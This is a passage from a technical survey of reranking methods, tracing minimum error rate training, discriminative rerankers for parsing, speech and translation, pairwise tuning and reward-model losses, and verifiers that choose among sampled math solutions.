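Most of the improvement came from the weights and the word count. A language model multiplies a sentence's probability by a number below one for each word, so it favours short sentences, and the positive weight on the word count offset this. The dictionary count added almost nothing, and with only 251 test sentences a gain of 0.2 BLEU points could easily be chance.

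To train the weights, Och and Ney turned the scores into probabilities:

P(E | F) = exp(score(E, F)) / sum of exp(score(E′, F)) over all translations E′

They then looked for the weights that make the reference translations most probable. Nobody can add up the scores of all possible English sentences, so they added up the scores of those on an N-best list instead. Often the list contained none of the references, so they treated the listed candidate with the fewest word errors, the oracle candidate, as the reference.

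This method has one best solution, which a program can reliably find, but it optimizes something slightly different from translation quality. A change of weights that makes a winning candidate more probable counts as an improvement, even though the system's output stays the same. Och and Ney ended by suggesting that tuning the weights directly on the error rate might be better.

### Minimum error rate training

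Och (2003) showed in *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* how to tune the weights to minimize the error rate directly. A small change to a weight usually leaves every winning candidate in place, so the number of errors stays the same until a different candidate wins and the number jumps. Methods that follow a slope downhill don't work here because the error rate is flat between jumps.

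Och's solution is easiest to see with a single weight, γ, on the language-model score. For each candidate,

total = recogniser score + γ × language-model score

Both scores are fixed, so the total plotted against γ is a straight line. The line's height at γ = 0 is the recogniser score, and its slope is the language-model score. Here are the four candidates for "Set chart switch resolution to high" again, with invented scores.

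| Candidate | Wrong words | Recogniser score | Language-model score | Total at γ = 0.05 | Total at γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set charts which resolution to five | 3 | −10.0 | −18 | −10.90 | −13.60 |
| Set chart switch resolution to five | 1 | −10.3 | −15.5 | −11.08 | −13.40 |
| Set chart switch resolution to high | 0 | −10.4 | −14 | −11.10 | −13.20 |
| Set chart switch resolution to on | 1 | −10.6 | −16 | −11.40 | −13.80 |

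At γ = 0.05 the first candidate wins, and at γ = 0.2 the correct one does. The winner can change only where two lines cross, and the crossing point follows from setting the two totals equal:

−10.0 − 18γ = −10.4 − 14γ, so γ = 0.1

The line for "chart switch … five" would overtake the first candidate at γ = 0.12, but by then "high" is already ahead of both. The line for "on" is never the highest, since "high" has better scores from both models. Changing the weight can therefore produce only two outputs for this command, one with three wrong words when γ is below 0.1 and one with no wrong words when it is above 0.1.

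One sentence is not enough to choose a weight, because a value that works for one sentence may cause errors in another. Suppose the tuning set has two more commands. As γ increases, the winner for command B goes from one wrong word to none at γ = 0.2, and the winner for command C goes from none to two at γ = 0.4. The program merges the crossing points from all the commands and adds up the errors in each interval.

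| Value of γ | "Set chart switch…" | Command B | Command C | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Any weight between 0.2 and 0.4 is optimal on these lists. The program checks four intervals that together cover every possible value of γ, so it cannot have missed a better one. It works the same way for BLEU, except that it adds up matching word sequences and sentence lengths, then computes the score for each interval from those totals.

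A real system has several weights. Macherey, Och and colleagues (2008), in *Lattice-based Minimum Error Rate Training for Statistical Machine Translation*, set out the full procedure:

1. Translate the tuning sentences with the current weights and save an N-best list for each.
2. Choose a direction, meaning a fixed proportion in which to change the weights, and let γ be the distance moved. Each candidate's total is still a straight line in γ.
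3. For each sentence, find the lines that are highest somewhere and the points where they cross.
4. Merge the crossing points of all sentences and move to the interval with the fewest errors.
5. Repeat with other directions, then translate the sentences again with the new weights and add any new candidates to the lists. Stop when no new candidates appear and the weights no longer move.

The new translations in the last step are needed because the lists contain only what the old weights favoured. For example, a large positive weight on the word count might look harmless on a list where the candidates are all about the same length. In the next search, it could produce absurdly long translations that were never on the list. Adding these to the list lets the next round of tuning avoid weights that favour them.

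Like the 1991 method, this procedure moves along one direction at a time and can get stuck in a local optimum. The search along each direction is exact, but an exact search over all the weights together takes time that grows exponentially with the number of tuning sentences. Och and Ney's earlier method always found its optimum, but it optimized the wrong quantity. Translation researchers mostly accepted the risk of getting stuck. Neubig and Watanabe, surveying twelve years of work, describe tuning the weights for accuracy as fundamental to virtually all modern statistical translation systems, and trace it to Och's two papers. Tuning also fits the weights to any flaws in the metric used.

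Macherey and colleagues replaced the lists with lattices. A lattice can hold too many paths to check one by one, but they proved that the number of paths that can score highest along a search direction is never greater than the number of links in the lattice. In the sentence with ten two-way choices and 1,024 versions, each choice has a single value of γ at which one option overtakes the other. As γ increases, the highest-scoring version changes at most ten times, so at most eleven versions ever score highest. The argument holds for any source language because it depends only on the scores adding up along a path. In their experiments, lattices made tuning considerably faster and the translations moderately better.

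### Which features earned their weight

Once a program could set the weights, adding a feature took little work, and researchers could test hundreds of ideas about language. Och led the best-known attempt to do this, a summer workshop at Johns Hopkins University, and he and his colleagues published the results in 2004 as *A Smorgasbord of Features for Statistical Machine Translation*. They reranked lists of Chinese-to-English translations using features that ranged from word counts to full grammatical analyses, and tuned the weights to maximize BLEU.

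The most useful single feature was the probability from IBM's Model 1, the most basic translation model in the 1993 paper, which ignores word order and checks only whether each source word has a plausible counterpart somewhere in the translation. Features based on grammar, for which the organisers had higher hopes, helped little, partly because parsers, the programs that supply grammatical analyses, had been built for well-formed text. The parser in the study gave higher probabilities to the system's flawed output than to human translations, so its probability was a poor guide to grammatical quality.

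The success of Model 1 fits the results of neural reranking. Model 1, an old word-by-word model, and Sutskever's network both compare the candidate with the source sentence, and their mistakes differ from those of the system that produced the list.

Neural translation systems later made the noisy-channel formula look obsolete, because they estimate P(E | F) directly. In 2019 researchers at Facebook brought its two factors back for reranking. Yee and colleagues, in *Simple and Effective Noisy Channel Modeling for Neural Machine Translation*, and Ng and colleagues, in the company's entry to that year's WMT translation competition, scored each candidate with three neural models. In its basic form, the score is

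log P(E | F) + λ₁ log P(F | E) + λ₂ log P(E)

The first term is the translation system's own score, the second comes from a system trained to translate in the opposite direction, and the third comes from a language model. If a translation leaves out a clause, the first and third terms may barely fall, but the reverse system will give the source sentence a low probability because nothing in the translation accounts for that clause. Yee and colleagues found that this reranker did better than a combination of several ordinary translation systems. Ng and colleagues' entry came first in human evaluation in all four of its translation directions.

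Och and Ney had already mentioned that one score could combine translation models for both directions. With a weight of 0 on the first term and weights of 1 on the others, the formula is the one IBM used in 1990. A neural model of P(E | F) can now produce the list, so the reverse model, which takes a lot of compute, has to score only a few dozen finished sentences.

### Large language models and verifiers in the same sum

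Current speech recognisers use the log-linear score with a bigger language model. Jurafsky and Martin give the standard version in their 2026 draft, where X is the recording and Y a candidate transcript:

score(Y | X) = (1 / length of Y) × log P(Y | X) + λ log P_LM(Y)

The first term is the recogniser's log probability, divided by the transcript's length in characters so that short transcripts have no built-in advantage. Och and Ney's word count addresses the same problem. P_LM can come from a large language model, which does not need the recording as input. Engineers choose λ using recordings held back from training.

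The sum could just as well include a verifier. If V is the verifier's probability that a solution is correct and P is the generator's probability of writing that solution, a log-linear reranker would choose the solution with the highest value of

log V + λ log P

Cobbe and colleagues rank by V alone, which amounts to setting λ to zero. This is defensible when the solutions are random samples, because the generator already draws probable solutions more often, and adding a term for P would count their probability twice. A search lists each sentence once, however probable it is, so a speech reranker that dropped the recogniser's score would lose the evidence from the sound.

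Length is a second reason to be careful. Suppose a generator gives each word of its solutions a probability of 0.8. A 100-word solution then has a log probability of −22.3, and a 150-word solution has one of −33.5. The difference is 11.2, while the difference between the logarithms of verifier scores of 0.9 and 0.1 is only 2.2. With λ = 1, the reranker would therefore rank the shorter solution first even if the verifier gave it 0.1 and the longer one 0.9. To avoid this, λ would have to be small, or the generator's score would have to be divided by length, as in speech recognition.

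Adding the two scores makes more sense when a system chooses one step of a solution at a time, because single steps differ in length much less than whole solutions do. Khalifa and colleagues did this in *GRACE* (2023). Their generator proposes several next steps, a second model trained on correct and incorrect steps scores each one, and the system adds β times this score to 1 − β times the generator's log probability. β plays the same role as the weight that speech engineers put on a language model.

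## Training rerankers on a system's own mistakes

The language models that rescored speech and translation lists learned from ordinary text, which contains few of the mistakes that recognisers and translation systems make. Minimum error rate training used those mistakes, but only to set a couple of dozen weights. Discriminative reranking trains the whole reranker on such mistakes. Developers run the existing system on inputs whose correct output they know, measure the error of each candidate in the resulting lists, and train a second model to give the better candidates higher scores.

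### Parse trees

Michael Collins published the method in 2000 for parsing, the task of working out a sentence's grammatical structure. His existing parser built a tree one decision at a time and multiplied the probabilities of the decisions, which makes some simple facts about language hard to use. In the full account of the work, *Discriminative Reranking for Natural Language Parsing*, Collins and Koo (2005) give the example of a program that labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Nearly every sentence contains a verb, but to use this fact the program must track whether it has produced one yet, which doubles its number of states. A reranker works on the finished analysis, so it needs only one feature, which is 1 if there is a verb and 0 if not.

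The reranker's score for a tree x is a log-linear score with a very large number of features:

F(x) = a₀ × L(x) + a₁h₁(x) + a₂h₂(x) + …

L(x) is the log probability from the original parser. There are about 500,000 features h, each equal to 1 if the tree contains a particular fragment, such as a grammar rule or pair of words, and 0 otherwise.

For training, the original parser produced about a million trees for 36,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. On each list, Collins and Koo treated the most accurate tree as the correct one, even if it had errors. The margin M of any other tree is F(best tree) − F(other tree), and the reranker makes a ranking error whenever M is zero or less. A count of ranking errors is flat between jumps, like the error rate in Och's tuning, so they minimised a smooth substitute:

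loss = sum of S × e^(−M) over all the other trees

S measures how much worse the other tree is than the best one, so serious mistakes matter more. With every S set to 1, the loss is at least the number of ranking errors, because e^(−M) is at least 1 when M is zero or negative. The training program repeatedly picked the single feature and weight change that reduced the loss most. After about 90,000 rounds, only 11,673 features had nonzero weights.

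The reranker raised the parser's F-measure from 88.2% to 89.75%, which removed about 13% of the error. (The F-measure combines the share of the parser's phrases that are correct with the share of all correct phrases that it found.) Eugene Charniak's 2000 parser was about as accurate with similar features built in, but reranking made new features much easier to add. In *Coarse-to-fine n-best parsing and MaxEnt discriminative reranking*, Charniak and Johnson (2005) also adopted reranking and devised a way to produce better lists of 50 trees for it.

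A parser makes unusually few mistakes on sentences from its own training data, so a reranker trained on its N-best lists for those sentences would learn from mistakes unlike the ones the parser makes on new sentences. To avoid this, Collins and Koo divided the 36,000 sentences into blocks of 2,000 and parsed each block with a model trained on the other 34,000.

### The perceptron update

In 2004 Roark, Saraclar and Collins, in *Corrective Language Modeling for Large Vocabulary ASR with the Perceptron Algorithm*, applied the idea to speech with a simpler training rule. Their features were counts of the words, word pairs and word triples in a candidate, alongside the recogniser's own score. All the weights on the counts start at zero. For each training recording x, the program does the following:

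1. Find z, the candidate with the highest score under the current weights.
2. Find y, the candidate with the fewest word errors.
3. If z and y differ, add the features of y to the weights and subtract those of z.

The last step is the perceptron update. With w for the weights and Φ for a candidate's features, it is

w ← w + Φ(x, y) − Φ(x, z)

Suppose z is "Set charts which resolution to five" and y is "Set chart switch resolution to high". The words "set", "resolution" and "to" occur in both, so their weights stay the same. The weights of "chart", "switch" and "high" go up by 1, and those of "charts", "which" and "five" go down by 1. The weights of four word pairs, such as "chart switch", also go up by 1, and those of four others, such as "charts which", go down by 1. If the program uses only words and pairs, y gains 7 points and z loses 7, so one update shifts the difference between their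 scores by 14 points in y's favor, which can put y ahead.

This update also penalises "five" in every other sentence, although the next speaker may well say it. If the system wrongly drops "five" from a later recording, the update for that recording will raise the weight again. Roark and colleagues also averaged the weights over all training steps, so the result depends less on the last few examples.

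Suppose some weight vector of length 1 scores y above every other candidate by at least δ on every training list, and the features of y are always within a distance R of any other candidate's. The perceptron is then guaranteed to make at most R²/δ² updates, no matter how many candidates are on each list. This matters most for lattices, which can hold very many candidates. In practice, though, longer lists may be harder to separate, and for real speech there may be no weights that separate every list.

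Roark and colleagues trained on 276,726 utterances from telephone conversations. They divided these into 28 parts and produced the lattices for each part with a language model trained on the other 27. Without this precaution, the reranker brought no improvement. The word error rate was also 0.4 points higher when they used the human transcript as y instead of the best path in the lattice. This is probably because the transcript can contain words that are not in the lattice, and rewarding those words doesn't help the reranker choose between paths.

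Their longer paper, *Discriminative n-gram language modeling* (2006), compares the perceptron with a second training method, which uses the same kind of probabilities as Och and Ney's 2002 method and penalises large weights. The table gives word error rates on the 2002 development set and the 2003 test set. The stronger recogniser replaces the trigram model's score with one from a language model that uses the previous five words and was trained on 150 million more words of text.

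| Reranker | Basic, 2002 | Basic, 2003 | Stronger, 2002 | Stronger, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2% | 38.2% | 37.1% | 36.4% |
| Perceptron, lattices | 37.9% | 36.9% | 36.6% | 35.7% |
| Perceptron, lists of 1,000 | 38.0% | 37.2% | 36.6% | 35.7% |
| Second method, lattices | 37.3% | 36.5% | 36.2% | 35.5% |
| Second method, lists of 1,000 | 37.4% | 36.7% | 36.3% | 35.4% |

Lists of 1,000 candidates worked almost as well as lattices, even though the best candidates on the training lists had an error rate of 16.7%, compared with 12.2% for the best paths in the lattices. Rerankers could therefore use lists with little loss, and so use features that depend on the whole sentence, which a program can compute for a list but not efficiently for a lattice. Collins, Roark and Saraclar tried grammatical features on such lists in *Discriminative Syntactic Language Modeling for Speech Recognition*,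 but the features lowered the error rate by only a further 0.3%. Grammatical features had also helped less than hoped in the Johns Hopkins translation workshop.

The improvement was smaller with the stronger recogniser, probably because the larger language model had already corrected some of the mistakes the reranker would have fixed. In 2004 Roark and colleagues suspected instead that their reranker had learned from the basic recogniser's mistakes and didn't fit the stronger one's. But the perceptron in the later paper has a different feature set for the stronger recogniser, which suggests it was trained separately, and it still gained only 0.5 points on the 2002 set.

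Discriminative training also needs transcribed speech, which is scarce. *Hallucinated N-Best Lists for Discriminative Language Modeling* addresses this by simulating a recogniser's errors on ordinary text, which produces a list of plausible mistakes for each sentence without a recording.

### Translation and pairwise tuning

Choosing a single best candidate is harder in translation, because two very different translations can be equally good. *Discriminative Reranking for Machine Translation* (Shen, Sarkar and Och, 2004) also used much longer lists, with 1,000 candidates per sentence compared with an average of 27 for Collins's parser. If only the top candidate counts as good, training treats the other 999 as bad, although many are nearly as good.

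They tried two variants of the perceptron that avoid this. One learns to score the candidates at the top of the list above those at the bottom and ignores those in the middle. The other compares pairs of candidates, but only if they are at least 20 ranks apart and one's rank number is at most half the other's. It also requires wider margins near the top of the list, because only the first choice affects the output.

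Shen and colleagues trained on lists for 993 Chinese sentences from the Johns Hopkins workshop and tested on 878 others. The original system had a BLEU score of 31.6. The pairwise method raised it to 32.9 with 20 features, the same score that minimum error rate training had reached with the workshop's best combination of features. The 95% confidence range was about 0.9 points either way, too wide to show that any of the methods was better than the others. With 56 features, the pairwise method hadn't settled on a set of weights after 10,000 rounds, so it could not yet use many features at once, which was the main benefit expected of discriminative reranking.

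*Tuning as Ranking* (Hopkins and May, 2011) made larger feature sets practical by treating tuning as ordinary yes-or-no classification. The paper illustrates this with three translations of "il ne va pas", each with two features.

| Candidate | Features | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| he does not go | (3, 8) | 0.42 |
| he goes not | (2, 4) | 0.28 |
| she not go | (6, 1) | 0.12 |

"He goes not" is better than "she not go", so the weights w should satisfy

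w · (2, 4) > w · (6, 1), which is the same as w · (−4, 3) > 0

The difference (−4, 3) therefore becomes a training example labeled "yes", and its opposite, (4, −3), becomes one labeled "no". Any standard program that fits a linear classifier to such examples returns weights that the translation system can use directly.

A list of 1,000 candidates has about half a million pairs, so Hopkins and May drew 5,000 pairs at random for each sentence. They discarded pairs whose candidates differed by less than 0.05 in quality and kept the 50 with the largest differences, because separating good translations from bad ones matters more than ordering translations of similar quality. They then extended the lists and repeated the process, as in minimum error rate training.

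They first tested the method on artificial data whose true weights they had chosen. Minimum error rate training soon failed to recover these weights as the number of features grew, while pairwise tuning recovered them almost perfectly with anything from 10 to 1,000 features. The table shows BLEU scores on real translations into English. The phrase-based systems had 15 basic features and between 1,828 and 6,333 in the extended set. The syntax-based systems had 19 basic features and between 277 and 517 in the extended set.

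| System | Minimum error rate training, basic | Pairwise, basic | Pairwise, extended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urdu, phrase-based | 17.7 | 18.2 | 18.1 |
| Urdu, syntax-based | 21.4 | 22.2 | 22.8 |
| Arabic, phrase-based | 41.2 | 41.1 | 41.9 |
| Arabic, syntax-based | 39.0 | 39.0 | 40.3 |
| Chinese, phrase-based | 22.2 | 22.5 | 22.7 |
| Chinese, syntax-based | 22.7 | 22.9 | 23.5 |

With the basic features, the two methods performed about equally well. With the extended sets, minimum error rate training produced BLEU scores near zero. The extra features usually helped the other method, but in the phrase-based Urdu system they raised the score on the tuning sentences from 20.4 to 21.6 and slightly lowered the score on new sentences, presumably because over 2,000 weights were too many for 923 tuning sentences.

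Och's method tunes directly for BLEU over a whole corpus, an advantage that pairwise tuning gives up. Corpus BLEU isn't a sum of sentence scores, so Hopkins and May had to label their pairs with an approximation that scores one sentence at a time.

### The same loss in a reward model

Developers of language models train reward models in much the same way. A reward model is a network that scores answers, and a common kind learns from people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. Let y⁺ be the better output for an input x, y⁻ the worse one, and σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)). If pairwise tuning uses logistic regression as its classifier, the two losses for one pair are

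pairwise tuning: −log σ(w · Φ(x, y⁺) − w · Φ(x, y⁻))

reward model: −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The loss is the same function of the difference between two scores. It is 0.69 if the scores are equal, 0.13 if the better output leads by 2, and 2.13 if it trails by 2. Collins and Koo also wrote down a loss for a whole list:

log(1 + sum of e^(−M) over the other candidates)

With only one other candidate, this becomes log(1 + e^(−M)), which equals −log σ(M). The reward-model loss is therefore the parsing loss for a list of two candidates. In early tests, Collins and Koo got similar accuracy from this loss and the exponential one, but their training method was about 85 times slower with this loss, so they didn't use this loss on the full data.

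The methods differ most in the score itself. Hopkins and May used a weighted sum of hand-designed features, while a reward model's r is a neural network that reads the text directly. The labels also come from different sources. A program can quickly compare thousands of translations with a reference and keep only the clearest pairs, whereas each human comparison takes time and often records only which answer the person preferred, not by how much. But people can compare answers to open-ended requests, which have no reference.

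### Scoring an output without a reference

A pairwise loss trains a model to order the candidates for one input but doesn't make its scores comparable between inputs. If the two candidates for one sentence score 5 and 3, and those for another score −2 and −4, the loss is the same for both pairs because it depends only on the difference between the scores. The scores may therefore be no guide to whether the best candidate on a list is any good.

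Quality estimation addresses this question. Blatz and colleagues studied it for translation in 2004 under the name confidence estimation. Developers use references or human judgments to label a system's past outputs, then train a model that receives only the source text and the output, so that it can also judge new translations. If the label z is 1 for an acceptable output and 0 for a bad one, and q is the model's estimate of the probability that the output is acceptable, a standard loss is

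−z log q − (1 − z) log(1 − q)

This loss depends on each output separately, so q can be interpreted without comparing it with the scores of other outputs. A translation service could publish outputs with q above 0.9 and send the rest to an editor, which it couldn't safely do with scores from pairwise training. Of the older methods, this one is closest to a verifier's task, which is also to judge a single output without access to the right answer. But a mathematics problem usually has a definite answer, while developers of quality-estimation systems have to decide how good a translation must be to count as acceptable.

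In 1989 Chow and Schwartz had already suggested using wrong candidates to test a grammar, which also accepts or rejects one sentence at a time. Developers usually generated random sentences from a grammar and read them to find nonsense it accepted, but a recogniser would never produce many of those sentences. They proposed giving the grammar all the known wrong candidates from a recogniser's lists, so that a person would have to read only the ones it accepted.

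### A neural reranker for translation

*Discriminative Reranking for Neural Machine Translation* (Lee, Auli and Ranzato, 2021) replaced the designed features with a large transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The transformer takes the source sentence and a candidate translation as input and returns a score. It can learn to detect a missing clause without a feature designed for that purpose, provided the training lists contain enough examples.

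The training target covers the whole list. The reranker learns to reproduce how a chosen metric, such as BLEU, is distributed over the candidates. One way to turn quality scores into such a distribution is

target share of a candidate = e^(quality / T) / sum of e^(quality / T) over the list

where T controls how strongly the best candidates dominate. With T = 0.1, the three translations of "il ne va pas" would get shares of 77%, 19% and 4%. Collins and Koo's list loss would assign 100% to "he does not go" and nothing to the others. Graded shares suit translation better, because two almost equally good candidates get almost equal targets, which deals with the problem that Shen and colleagues had with a single best candidate.

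In tests on four translation directions, Lee and colleagues' discriminative reranker improved on beam search by up to 4 BLEU points. They also found that it complements generative rerankers, such as the noisy-channel method. This makes sense because a reverse translation model and a language model learn only from good sentences, while the discriminative reranker also learns from the translation system's bad ones.

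### Training the generator on its own lists

Candidate lists can also improve the generator directly, a use that Chow and Schwartz mentioned for their algorithm in 1989. Discriminative training of a recogniser raises the score of the correct sentence relative to its competitors, so it needs competitors to train on. Developers had been getting these from a quick approximate search or from general statistics about typical errors, whereas an N-best list contains the actual competitors for each recording. By 2006, according to Roark and colleagues, the best acoustic models in the annual evaluations on telephone speech always used some form of discriminative training, including methods that minimise word errors over a lattice.

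Minimum risk training, which researchers applied to neural translation in 2016, lowers the generator's expected error over a set of its own outputs. If q is a candidate's share of the total probability on the list and e is its error, then

risk = sum of q × e over the list

Suppose three candidates have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and contain 3, 1 and 0 wrong words. The risk is 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.8 wrong words. If a candidate's log probability rises slightly, the risk changes at a rate of q × (e − risk), where q is the candidate's share and e is its number of wrong words. This rate is +0.6 for the first candidate, −0.24 for the second and −0.36 for the third. Training therefore makes the first candidate less probable and the other two more probable, including the second, because its one wrong word is fewer than the current average of 1.8.

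This brings the training goal closer to the metric, but the generator must produce and score several outputs for every training sentence. Bhattacharyya, Rooshenas and colleagues (2020) note in *Energy-Based Reranking* that most developers of neural translation systems still trained them to make the reference translations probable, because this is efficient and stable. The researchers left the translation system's training unchanged and trained a separate reranker to make up for the mismatch between that training goal and BLEU.

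Developers of language models now often fine-tune on selected outputs, which keeps the simple training goal. They sample several answers to each problem, keep those that a scorer or an automatic check accepts, and train the generator to make these more probable, as if a person had written them. In the example above, only the candidate with no wrong words would remain. The rejected answers don't directly affect training, whereas the perceptron and minimum risk training use such answers to teach the model what to avoid.

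## Training language models to verify sampled solutions

A system's rejected answers can also help train a separate model to choose among candidate answers. Between November 2020 and October 2021, three research groups did this with pretrained language models, which had learned from large amounts of ordinary text before being trained on any candidates.

### Story continuations

Nichols, Gao and Gomez (2020), in *Collaborative Storytelling with Large-scale Neural Language Models*, built a game in which a person and a program take turns adding sentences to a story. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, on books and on 140,000 stories from an internet forum. On each of the program's turns, this model sampled several possible next sentences. A ranker then scored each sentence given the story so far, and the program used the one with the highest score. The ranker was a second copy of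 the fine-tuned model with an extra layer that outputs a number.

To get training data, Nichols and colleagues paid people online to play. On the program's turns, the player picked the best of ten sentences. One of the ten was a string of random words, and if a player picked it, they discarded the whole story. Their 2,000 training stories contain about 20,000 choices. They added artificial choices from the forum stories, in which the true next sentence is labeled as the best choice and the other nine options are sentences from later in the story.

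The ranker converts the ten scores into shares that add up to 1, with each share proportional to e^score. The usual loss for such a model is the negative logarithm of the chosen sentence's share, the same as Collins and Koo's list loss for parse trees.

On new stories, the ranker's first choice matched the player's only 23.3% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. Several sentences may continue a story equally well, so it was more useful to test whether people found the chosen sentence acceptable. They accepted 39.8% of all the generator's sentences and 62% of the ranker's first choices. The 62% comes from only 100 choices, so it could be off by about ten points, but chance is very unlikely to explain the 22-point gap. On average, between three and four of the nine real candidates were acceptable, so a perfect ranker would probably have found an acceptable one much more often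 than this ranker did.

### Arithmetic expressions

Most mathematics problems have a definite answer, so a program can label the candidates and no one has to be paid to do it. *Generate & Rank* (Shen, Yin and colleagues, 2021) used such labels in a system that turns a word problem into an arithmetic expression. (The first author is not the Shen of the 2004 translation paper.) For example, if 12 workers finish a project in 25 days, the number who could finish it in 20 days is 25 × 12 / 20. One wrong symbol in an expression usually makes the answer wrong, whereas a translation with one odd word may still be useful.

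A single pretrained network, mBART, served as both generator and ranker. Beam search produced ten expressions, the ranker estimated the probability that each was correct, and the system returned the one with the highest estimate. For training, an expression counted as correct if it gave the same number as the reference. Shen and colleagues also made incorrect expressions by slightly altering correct ones, for instance by changing an operator or swapping the two sides of a division. They generated a new set of candidates after every pass through the training data.

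On Math23K, a collection of 23,162 Chinese problems, the complete system solved 85.4% of the test problems. The generator alone, trained without a ranking task, solved 80.8%. The table's other two figures separate the effect of training the two parts together from the effect of selection.

| Training | Generator's first choice | Ranker's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Generator and ranker separately | 80.8% | 83.2% |
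| Both together | 83.4% | 85.4% |

More than half of the improvement came from a better generator. Joint training raised the accuracy of the generator's first choice by 2.6 points, and selection then added 2.0. The shared network may have learned about typical mistakes from the ranking task, but the generator may also have benefited from the extra passes through the data.

A second experiment compared sources of training candidates for the ranker.

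| Source of candidates | New set for each pass | Same set throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Random expressions from the training data | 75.2% | 69.7% |
| Generator | 84.2% | 83.2% |
| Generator and altered expressions | 85.4% | 83.1% |

When the ranker trained with random expressions, the system did worse than the generator alone. Most random expressions have nothing to do with the problem, so the ranker learned little about rejecting the near misses on a real list. Roark and colleagues saw a similar result in speech recognition, where their reranker brought no improvement until it trained on realistic lists. Generating new candidates during training also helped. Shen and colleagues suspect that a ranker memorises wrong expressions if it trains on the same ones repeatedly, and that old candidates no longer represent a generator that has since changed.

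The complete system's advantage over plain mBART grew with the length of the expression, from 0.6 points for problems with one operation to 7.9 for three and 10.6 for four.

### Worked solutions

A month later, Cobbe and colleagues published their verifier, along with GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 school mathematics problems. The problems take two to eight steps, and the people who wrote them also wrote solutions in ordinary sentences. When a generator with 6 billion parameters had to give the answer without writing out any steps, its accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%.

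They trained and used the verifier as follows:

1. Fine-tune a GPT-3 model for two epochs, or passes, on the 7,500 training problems and their solutions. This model is the generator.
2. Sample 100 solutions to each training problem at a temperature of 0.7. Label a solution as correct if its final answer matches the reference and as incorrect otherwise. This gives about 750,000 labelled solutions.
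3. Copy the generator, add a small component that outputs a score, and train the copy for one epoch on the labelled solutions. The copy is the verifier.
4. For each new problem, sample 100 solutions and return the one with the highest score.

The generator trains for only two epochs because longer training makes it overconfident. The accuracy of its single best answer kept improving over many more epochs, but its samples became less varied, and fewer problems had a correct solution among 100 samples.

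The verifier makes a prediction after every token (a word or part of a word), not just at the end. Let v be its prediction after a given token, and let z be 1 if the whole solution is correct and 0 if it isn't. The loss is

average of (v − z)² over the tokens + language-modelling loss

The second term is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token of a written solution. To see what the first term teaches, suppose that a fraction q of the solutions with a certain beginning turn out to be correct. The average loss at that point is

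q(1 − v)² + (1 − q)v²

The derivative of the expected loss with respect to v is 2(v − q), so the loss is lowest at v = q. An ideal verifier would therefore output, after each token, the probability that the solution will end in the right answer. In one example, a solution gives a total of $64 when the amounts add up to $88, and the verifier's score drops after the mistake.

Cobbe and colleagues also tried a verifier that scores only the finished solution. It learned faster at first but soon began to overfit, and the token-by-token version ended up better. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, removed most of this difference. The language-modelling loss also improved the verifier, presumably because a model that predicts solutions well is better at telling them apart.

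With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator and a verifier of the same size solved slightly more problems than a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that gave one answer. Adding the verifier therefore helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. With few training problems, however, the verifier did not help. Cobbe and colleagues think that a verifier trained on little data memorises the right answers before it learns to recognise correct reasoning.

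Sampling and verifying with the smaller model takes about seven times as much computation per problem as using the large model. The computation needed to process a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so generating and scoring 100 solutions with 6-billion-parameter models takes about 200 × 6 = 1,200 units, compared with 175 for one solution from the large model.

The 6-billion-parameter system improved as the number of samples per problem rose to 400 and got worse beyond that, probably because a larger set is more likely to include wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. Taking a vote on the final answer among the highest-scoring solutions improved results further. The best number of solutions to include in the vote was three to five with 100 samples and about 30 with 3,200.

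A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues took this as a sign that verifiers often rely on rough cues and don't check the reasoning thoroughly.

### Rerankers and verifiers item by item

The table compares this verifier with the discriminative rerankers that researchers built for parsing, speech and translation.

| | Discriminative reranker | Verifier on GSM8K |
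|---|---|---|
| Label | closeness to a reference, such as word errors or BLEU | right or wrong final answer |
| Input | features of a finished candidate, later the source sentence and candidate as text | problem and solution as text |
| Architecture | weighted sum of features, later a transformer | GPT-3 model with a small added component |
| List | highest-scoring outputs of a search | 100 random samples |
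| Loss | usually compares candidates on the same list | squared error for each solution separately, plus language-modelling loss |
| Source of realistic mistakes | a generator trained on other parts of the data | a generator trained for only two epochs |

The greatest difference is in how candidates are labeled. Translation researchers had to use a similarity metric such as BLEU, but every GSM8K answer is a whole number, so a program can check whether a solution's answer equals the reference answer. Any number of the 100 solutions can be correct, and there is no need to substitute the least bad candidate for a correct one, the way Och and Ney did. A label also means the same thing for every problem, so the verifier can learn from each solution separately, and its scores are comparable between problems, as in quality estimation. But the check covers only the last line, so a solution that reaches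 the right answer through faulty reasoning counts as correct.

Pretraining also matters. Roark and colleagues' reranker learned all its word weights from the N-best lists, whereas a GPT-3 verifier starts from a model that has already learned a lot about language and some arithmetic. This difference has more to do with when the systems were built than with their fields, because Lee and colleagues were already using a large transformer to rerank translations in 2021.

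The two methods also use computation differently. Chow and Schwartz introduced the N-best list to reduce computation, whereas generating 100 samples and scoring them with a verifier as large as the generator uses more computation to improve accuracy.

### Scoring the steps

A correct answer reached through faulty reasoning is a problem for a student who wants to learn the method. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) measured how often this happens by asking people to check the reasoning behind correct answers on GSM8K. In one problem, a man called Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. One of their generators correctly answered that he uses 12 masks in two days, but its solution included the line "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day".

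Uesato and colleagues compared two kinds of verifier, which they called reward models. An outcome-supervised reward model learns from whether the final answer is correct, like the verifier of Cobbe and colleagues. A process-supervised reward model learns to predict whether the steps so far are correct. To train the second kind, people marked the first serious mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. Every step before the mistake was labeled correct, and the step with the mistake and all later steps were labeled incorrect.

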